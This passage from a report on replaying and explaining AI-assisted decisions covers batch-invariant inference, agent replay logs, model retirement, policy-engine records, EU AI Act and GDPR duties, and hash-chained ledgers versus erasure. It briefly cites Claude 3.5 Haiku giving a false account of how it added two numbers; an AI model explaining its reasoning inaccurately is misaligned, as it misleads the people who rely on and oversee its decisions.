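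So if the letting agency's model were almost evenly split between "approve" and "refuse", the outcome could depend on how busy the server was. An ordinary log would not show this, because it would not include other users' requests.

### The cost of identical answers

The lab's fix makes the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. The fix slows the model down. Generating 1,000 short answers with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after the lab improved one component.

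Several papers address this slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing a reproducible answer can force the whole batch through the slower code, which cut throughput by 56% in its test. Its system generates text quickly, checks it with a computation of fixed shape, and rolls back where the two disagree. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape, so that it can keep the standard software. *Vosti* (2026) uses formal verification to prove in advance, under stated assumptions, that an implementation is deterministic.

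Detent keeps many of the fast routines but fixes the choices that the software would otherwise base on the batch size. In tests on two models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software. The deterministic modes built into SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. With Detent, the slowdown is no longer a strong reason to forgo reproducible answers in high-stakes decisions, at least for operators who run their own models.

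### What a replay has to hold fixed

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as a function of everything it depends on:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s is the random seed (a number that fixes the random choices), and M is the model's code and weights. D is the deployment, including the software version and the GPUs, T is the set of values that Detent fixes, and B is the state of the batch. Batch invariance means y stays the same for any B. A replay still requires the other five. An agent's prompt includes whatever the agent has retrieved or received from its tools.

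| Item | What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the exact model | A newer version answers |
| Prompt | The full text sent, with instructions and tool definitions | Someone has since edited the template |
| Retrieved documents | The text as the model received it | The same search now finds other passages |
| Tool results | Each request with its response, in order | The tool returns today's data |
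| Settings | The values actually sent, including temperature and seed | The replay uses a setting that never applied |
| Software | Versions of the program that runs the model, its fixed values, and the program that reads the answer | Additions happen in another order, or the same text counts as another decision |
| Hardware | The type and number of GPUs | The rounding differs |

These records can easily contain mistakes. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on invented financial tasks. For Anthropic's models, the logs listed a temperature of zero, but the requests didn't set one, so the provider's default applied. When the program that read an agent's answer couldn't find a valid decision, it filled in the last option on its list. The logs didn't mark these cases, so two decisions could match only because the program had failed to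 read both answers.

A rerun also requires a choice between letting the agent call its tools again and giving it the recorded responses. If it calls the tools again, a different outcome may come from the agent or from new data. Using the recorded responses rules out new data, but if the agent makes a new request, there will be no recorded response to return, so the experiment needs a rule for such requests.

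A reviewer also has to decide what counts as the same result. When Claude Sonnet 4 ran three times on each of 50 cases involving faulty data, it reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. For a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", so comparing only the final decisions would not reveal that just the first run recorded a call to the tool that escalates a problem to a person.

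The number of runs matters too. Khatchadourian calculates that a system that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will produce the same answer on every run in 73% of three-run tests, but in only about 43% of eight-run tests. Anyone who claims that a decision "replays" should therefore state how many times they ran it.

A complete set of files may not be enough to replay a decision if nobody can tell which files belong together. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with records of 44 runs by agents that develop trading strategies. All 44 runs could be replayed when the files were organised by stage and linked, but none could when the same files were unorganised. A language model with a limited number of lookups searched the files, so a patient person might have done better, but the result supports storing the links of a why-graph along with the files.

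### Playing back a stored answer

Software that advertises "deterministic replay" often doesn't run the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which stores each model response under a hash of the full request. During a replay, the program around the model runs again and receives the stored response whenever it makes the same request. In strict mode, ActiveGraph compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference.

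This tests the surrounding program well. It can reveal, for example, that a step depended on the time of day. But it doesn't test the model, because the model's answer is taken from the record.

A later paper, *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026), separates seven meanings of "replay", ranging from having an identical file, through reaching the same decision, to finding the outside world in the state that the log implies. Nakajima checked 5,540 public logs at every point where someone might stop and resume a run, 317,296 points in all. The software could rebuild its own state at every one. At 36,251 points (11%), the log held a request to a model without the answer, so the run could not safely continue from there. At another 120,969 (38%), the run could continue only by using the stored answer instead of making a new call.

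A replay also can't undo what the original run did. An operator can start again from a point before an agent sent an email, and the new log won't contain the email, but the recipient will still have it. A live rerun might send it again, so the operator should connect the agent to test versions of its tools.

### What hosted models put out of reach

When a company uses a model over the internet, the provider controls most of the items in the table. The company can keep the prompt and the tool results but not the weights, and it usually can't choose the hardware or see the batch.

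Some providers have offered a seed setting to make answers more repeatable. OpenAI describes its version as a best effort and returns a "fingerprint" of its system's configuration, which may change a few times a year. Microsoft warns that responses can vary even when the seed and the fingerprint both match. The fingerprint is still worth storing, because if it has changed, a reviewer knows that the two runs used different configurations.

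A provider can also remove settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed temperature from the version of its developer interface dated 21 October 2026. Requests to that version now fail if they include temperature, so customers using it can't set temperature to zero.

The model may be retired before anyone disputes the decision. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, after which requests to it fail. It announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 11 December 2026 as the last day for the original GPT-5, with six months' notice. If an applicant complains a year after a refusal, the model used in the decision could easily be unavailable.

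Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again at some point. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after it shuts down a model. In both cases, replaying a decision would depend on the provider's cooperation.

A request may also reach a different model from the one it names. Databricks, which resells access to other companies' models, sometimes temporarily redirects requests for a retired model to a compatible replacement. A ledger should therefore record both the model the customer requested and, if the provider reports it, the model that answered.

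Anything a customer stores only with the provider is also at risk. OpenAI let developers keep prompts on its platform and refer to them by an identifier, then scheduled that service to close on 30 November 2026. After that, a developer whose log contained only the identifier would no longer be able to use it to retrieve the prompt.

An operator who expects to replay a decision years later needs an open-weight model, their own copy of the software, and access to the same type of GPU. Other operators can approximate the decision with whatever model is still available, but this tests a different model from the one originally used.

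### Running a rule again

Rules are much easier to rerun than models. The cap check in the loan example is one division and one comparison, which any computer will repeat exactly in ten years. The score check needs only the stored 0.62 and the minimum of 0.70, so a reviewer can confirm that the refusal followed from the score without running the model that produced it.

ProofWeave, by Lupo and colleagues, includes a replay function that re-evaluates a decision against its stored policy snapshot. A replay can't correct a false input. If the applicant really earned 2,900, the repayment would have been 31% of income and within the cap, but every replay would use the recorded 2,400 and put the repayment over the cap.

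*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a more formal version. One component decides whether an agent may take an action, and four others enforce the decision across the network, identities, devices and data. The deciding component reads the chain of people and agents who delegated the task, the proposed action, the policy, and what has already happened in the session. It uses no randomness, so the same four inputs always give the same decision. In a test version, a decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, so a company could recheck a million decisions in about 15 seconds.

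Tallam argues that an auditor can reproduce any decision from its evidence record, but the record as defined has no field for the state of the session. This matters for one of Tallam's examples, a rule that stops an agent from sending anything outside the company after it has read a confidential document. To replay a refusal under this rule, the auditor would have to know that the agent had already read such a document, perhaps from linked records. The auditor would also need the time of the decision, because permissions in this design expire.

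Policy software in everyday use has similar gaps. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes the records kept by an open-source program that evaluates rules. Each record can include the policy's revision, the input and the result. If a rule looked something up on another server, the record can also store the response, so a replay doesn't depend on what that server returns now. But when a record is too large to upload, the software drops these responses and sends the rest. Operators can also erase sensitive inputs. The record lists the erased fields, so a reviewer can see why the replay won't work.

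Stored inputs also let an operator try a different policy. Styra's *log-replay* runs past decisions against modified rules or data to find which would change. A lender could use this to count how many of last year's refusals would have passed a 40% cap.

Rerunning a single loan decision under a new policy shows clearly how the rules affect the outcome, but for an agent the results are valid only up to the first decision that changes. If the new policy had blocked the agent's third action, the agent would have done something else next, so the rest of the log describes a run that would not have happened.

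### Reproducing an answer without explaining it

Suppose the lender has kept everything in the table, and model version 7 returns 0.62 again. This shows that the record is enough to reproduce the score, and it is good evidence that nobody has since swapped the model or altered the inputs. It doesn't explain why the application scored 0.62 rather than 0.72, because the rerun only repeats the calculation.

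An exact replay reproduces errors as reliably as correct results. An exact rerun of Claude 3.5 Haiku's conversation about 36 + 59 would give 95 again, followed by the same false explanation that it carried the 1.

To learn what caused a decision, the reviewer has to change something. Khatchadourian recommends changing one component at a time, keeping the cases and conditions the same, and deciding beforehand which decisions should not change. Reproducible inference rules out server load as the reason for a different answer. A small edit could still change a nearly tied decision, so the reviewer should also try edits that ought not to matter, such as a new reference number.

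Without reproducible inference, the reviewer has to repeat both the original and the edited version. This also applies to ActiveGraph, where an operator can copy a 200-step run, change one setting at step 150 and rerun only the steps from there on. Nakajima presents this as a way to explore what would have happened otherwise. But new model calls after the change are live, so a single copy may differ from the original by chance rather than because of the change.

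The evidence covers only the inputs that someone tried. An application with ten yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, and changing each fact once tests just 10 of the 1,023 alternatives. In this invented case, that would miss the cause of a refusal:

| | Address as given | Different address |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | Refuse (the original) | Refuse |
| Regular income | Refuse | Approve |

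Testing the facts one at a time would identify neither as a cause, as with the two failed checks under the lender's policy A. Changing both shows that together they made the difference for this applicant. It doesn't show whether the same two facts would matter for the next applicant. It also doesn't show how the model combined them, which would take a method that looks inside the model, such as an attribution graph.

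## What European Union law requires to be recorded and explained

A lender can replay or explain a refusal only if it kept the records, and it may have little commercial reason to keep them. Two European Union laws affect what it keeps. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate products, and will require some of them to produce logs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over data about them, including a right to an explanation of some automated decisions and a right to have data erased. The right to erasure can conflict with keeping a permanent ledger.

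### Logs under the AI Act

The logging duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which fall into two groups. The first is sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or selecting job applicants. The second is AI in products, such as medical devices, that are already covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I. The Act also distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from a deployer, which uses it. A lender that buys a scoring system is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

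The main duty, as currently worded in the European Commission's *Article 12*, is that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. These purposes concern whether the system works safely in general and do not include explaining an individual decision to a person.

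The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list omits the model's version and the match threshold, so an investigator with only the minimum record couldn't tell how similar two faces had to be to count as a match.

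*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because they miss the unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight behind many serious failures. The argument is a good reason to record more, but it relies on a demanding reading of the law. Article 12 mentions the people involved only in its list of requirements for biometric systems, which suggests that lawmakers did not expect every log to include them.

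The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, whose duties include keeping the logs that are under their control (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

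A company must keep only the logs under its control. If a lender uses a scoring model over the internet, the provider may hold the log of the model's run while the lender holds the log of the officer's review. Article 12 doesn't require anyone to link the two. Six months is also a short time to keep logs for a dispute, because an applicant who complains a year after a refusal may find that the lender has lawfully deleted them. By comparison, the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* recovered the crash data more than five years after the crash.

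None of these articles requires a graph, a hash chain or a full account of the model's computation. A list of timestamped events in an ordinary database could be enough. Article 15 of the Act requires cybersecurity, but mainly against attacks by outsiders rather than against an operator who rewrites its own log. A why-graph and an evidence ledger are therefore one way for a lender to comply, and in several respects they go beyond what the Act requires.

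Article 12 also gives a refused applicant no right to see the log. Public bodies can seek access to it under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. A body that enforces equality law, for example, can ask the authority supervising the AI system for documentation kept under the Act, and that authority must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. Such a body could compare many refusals, which no single applicant could do.

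### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU published the amendments on 24 July 2026 and they entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Most of the logging duties would otherwise have applied six days later.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logging and log retention, Annex III systems (such as credit scoring) | 2 December 2027 |
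| Logging and log retention, Annex I systems (such as medical devices) | 2 August 2028 |
| Right to an explanation under Article 86 | 2 August 2026, though possibly with little effect yet |
| Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The amended Article 113 confirms the two logging dates, but many systems may stay outside the rules for longer. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption applies to a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can continue to sell identical units in 2029 without adding the logging capability. A lender could likewise keep using an unchanged scoring system. Frequent updates would make the exemption harder to rely on, although the amendments don't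 settle whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change.

A car like Uber's test vehicle will not come directly under Article 12 on either date, because vehicles are in Section B of Annex I, which lists products for which the Act leaves most requirements to sector-specific law. The European Union moved machinery to the same list in 2026. The European Commission must write health and safety rules for AI in machinery that reflect the Act's requirements, including those on logs, and the rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

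### Logging standards

Technical standards are meant to turn Article 12's general wording into specifications that engineers can build to. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Two standards that deal with logging were still drafts in 2025. The European prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the international ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems.

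In 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, giving late standards as one of its reasons. The amendments don't set a publication date for a logging standard, but they require the European Commission to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 12, and on the deployer's duties in Article 26. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the logging rules first apply.

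Publishing the ISO standard would not by itself create a presumption of compliance in the EU. A company designing a ledger now must therefore decide for itself which events are "relevant", and should keep the format easy to extend.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives individuals a right to an explanation, which the logging rules don't. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

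In the loan example, the lender would have to tell the applicant that a model produced a score, that the score fell below a minimum, and that an officer confirmed the refusal. The wording concerns the system's role in the procedure, which a why-graph shows well. It doesn't clearly require the lender to explain why the model returned 0.62.

The starting date of Article 86 is unclear. The article is in a chapter that the amendments did not postpone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, from an unofficial guide to the Act, gives 2 August 2026. But the right only covers high-risk systems, and the classification rules for Annex III don't apply until 2 December 2027. Read literally, the exemption for older systems also excludes every system already in use unless its design changes significantly after that date. So although Article 86 formally applies, a lender could argue that nobody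 can use it yet. An applicant refused today has a stronger case under the GDPR.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that the article may therefore add little to the GDPR in practice. That seems right for fully automated refusals, because the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86's main contribution could be that it also covers decisions in which a person takes part, as in both the loan and letting examples.

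The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively, not just inform them. Article 86 doesn't state that test, but the EU's highest court has adopted a similar one for the GDPR.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted a customer's right under the GDPR to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian mobile operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with the customer, known as CK, because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had judged her insufficiently creditworthy using an automated assessment.

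Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had. The company had told her that certain social and demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court found this insufficient. CK then asked the City of Vienna, the responsible authority, to enforce the decision. The city refused, although the company had provided nothing more, and CK went to court again.

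The information she had appeared to be wrong, because it showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

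The CJEU did not adopt this list. It ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand so that the person can respond to the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

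A whole why-graph would therefore be a poor explanation to give an applicant, even if every edge were correct. The lender needs the graph to write an accurate explanation, much as the King's College team used templates to turn parts of a graph into sentences.

The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept, as one form of explanation, telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is the counterfactual question from the loan example. A lender that has kept the model, the inputs and the rules can answer it without an attribution graph.

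The words "actually applied" matter most when a language model helps to decide. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added two numbers by carrying the 1 was concise and easy to understand, but the model had not used that method. A lender that gave an applicant a similarly inaccurate explanation for a refusal would risk failing the Court's test, even if the explanation was convincing.

The ruling also entitled CK to an explanation of any difference between the profile that led to the refusal and the result the company gave her. A ledger that identifies the exact profile the operator received could help prevent a company from explaining the wrong one by mistake.

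### Trade secrets

The company could not refuse to explain just because its method was secret. When it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU found an Austrian provision incompatible with this case-by-case approach because it excluded access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

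The person may therefore receive a short explanation while an authority examines the formula or other people's scores behind it. The authority would have reason to ask whether the company used this same material at the time, and an anchored ledger could help answer that. The company could give the authority the stored model and the relevant event, with proof that their hashes were in the ledger before the dispute. The Flight Recorder's separate event keys would let the company do this without disclosing every other applicant's file.

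This arrangement leaves the applicant dependent on the authority. The Vienna court had asked whether the information had to be detailed enough for CK to check that it was true. The CJEU confirmed her right to check the accuracy of her own data, but it did not require the company to give her everything needed to recalculate the score.

### What a refused applicant can ask for

In the loan example, the applicant's rights depend partly on what the officer did. If the officer considered the case independently, the lender could argue that the decision was not solely automated, but that argument is weaker if officers nearly always follow the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.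 The ruling concerned a score passed from one company to another, but similar reasoning might apply when a lender's officers routinely confirm its own model's output.

The applicant can ask for their personal data in any case. The table shows which parts of the loan graph would help the lender meet each duty, if it applies.

| Duty | What the lender must provide or keep | Relevant part of the graph |
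|---|---|---|
| GDPR access to data | The applicant's personal data | Application, credit file and model score |
| GDPR explanation | The procedure and principles actually applied | Both rules, the rule that combines them, and tested alternatives |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | The path from the model score to the refusal |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | The model run and its version, but not necessarily the lender's rules |

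The lender could give a useful explanation in a short letter. It would state that the repayment was 37.5% of income, above the 35% limit, and that a score based on the application and credit history was 0.62, below the minimum of 0.70. If the lender used policy A, it would add that either failure was enough for a refusal. If it had also run the model on the same application with a repayment of 780 and confirmed that the application would have passed both checks, it could report that too.

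The applicant could use this letter to correct a wrong income figure, ask for a smaller loan or argue that the cap was unfair, but the letter would not explain the score itself. The Court has not settled how much of a trained model's workings the "principles actually applied" cover, so a lender can't safely assume that giving one alternative result will always be enough.

### Permanent records and the right to erasure

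The GDPR lets people have their data erased in several circumstances, such as when an organisation no longer needs it for the purpose it was collected for. The organisation can refuse if it must keep the data by law or needs it for a legal claim, among other exceptions. Once the logging rules apply, a lender could probably refuse to erase a three-month-old log that the AI Act requires it to keep. It would need a separate justification for keeping the same log for ten years, because the amended Act leaves the GDPR unaffected.

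In a simple hash chain, deleting an applicant's entry makes verification fail. The usual solution is to keep personal data outside the chain and include only its hash:

cᵢ = H(dᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ cᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the personal data in record i, and cᵢ is its hash. The chain needs cᵢ but not dᵢ, so the lender can delete the data and a verifier can still recompute every link. The Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, separates its encrypted events from its chained records in this way. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a similar approach in a gateway that checks whether an AI agent may take an action. When someone requests erasure, the software clears the encrypted contents but keeps the row, so the chain stays unbroken.

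Another method is to encrypt the data and later destroy the key. This helps when copies remain in backups that are hard to edit, because nobody can read them without the key. It works for a single applicant's data only if that data has its own key and nobody has copied the key or the readable data.

The Flight Recorder's keys, which Bindschaedler and colleagues designed for selective disclosure, aren't well suited to erasing data by destroying its key. They all come from one master secret, so an operator that destroys one event's key can derive it again. Destroying the master secret would prevent this but make every event unreadable, including those the operator must keep. The operator would therefore have to delete the encrypted event itself, or redesign the recorder to use an independent random key for each person.

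### Why a hash can still be personal data

A hash can't be decrypted, but someone can sometimes work out what produced it by hashing guesses until one matches. If a ledger contains the hash of a nine-digit customer number, a program that tests ten million numbers a second can try all one billion possibilities in 100 seconds. A longer record can also be easy to guess if most of it is known. Someone who knows everything in a loan file except the outcome needs to hash only two versions, one with "approved" and one with "refused", to find out which one matches the ledger.

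Adding a long random secret before hashing prevents this:

cᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ dᵢ)

The lender keeps the secret, sᵢ, with the personal data and deletes both when it grants an erasure request. After that, anyone testing a guess about the data would also have to guess the secret. But the remaining row could still identify the applicant if it included a customer number, or a time that matched an entry in another system.

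Whether a hash counts as personal data also depends on who has it. The lender can match it to the applicant's file while that file exists. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, EU judges held that coded data may be personal for an organisation that can identify the people in it, but not for a recipient that realistically cannot. A hash in the lender's own ledger is therefore more likely to be personal data than a Merkle root (one hash computed from the hashes of many events) on a public blockchain.

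The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. It generally advises against storing personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles. It treats encrypted personal data as still personal, and warns that hashes can be too. It says organisations should keep identifying data off the chain, assess the risks beforehand and consider whether they need a blockchain at all. They can't excuse a failure to erase data by saying their chosen technology makes erasure impossible.

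Anchoring only an epoch root fits this advice much better than publishing records or individual hashes. But before it records the first application, the lender must design its system so that it can erase personal data, because nobody can remove a customer's name from a public blockchain afterwards.

Erasure can also harm the applicant's case, because the remaining hash can't show which income figure the lender used. The hash could confirm that an exact copy kept by the applicant matches the erased data if the lender added no secret before hashing, or supplied the secret with the copy. An applicant who may want to dispute a refusal should therefore request the data and the explanation before asking the lender to erase anything.

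### The US rule for broker-dealer records

US securities regulation approached permanent records differently. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs the records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. From 1997, it allowed them to store these records electronically only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, often called WORM ("write once, read many") storage.

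Write-once, read-many (WORM) storage suited finished documents better than databases that staff update throughout the day. Firms told the SEC that they often kept a separate WORM copy just to comply, while employees worked from another system. Firms can still use WORM storage, but since the SEC amended the rule in October 2022, they can instead use storage that permits changes if they keep a complete, timestamped audit trail from which they can recreate the original record. The trail must include every modification and deletion, when each happened and, where applicable, who made it.

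The amended rule doesn't require a hash chain. An audit trail alone doesn't prevent a dishonest firm from changing both a record and its history, so the SEC also relies on inspections and legal responsibility. The firm must have a senior executive or an outside party formally undertake to give regulators access to the records.

An audit trail of this kind doesn't solve the erasure problem. The SEC's rule requires a firm to be able to recreate a deleted record for the rest of its retention period, often three or six years, but after an erasure under the GDPR the firm should no longer be able to recreate the personal data. A firm subject to both would have to keep the original recoverable while a valid legal duty or claim justified it, then delete the record and the old versions in its audit trail.
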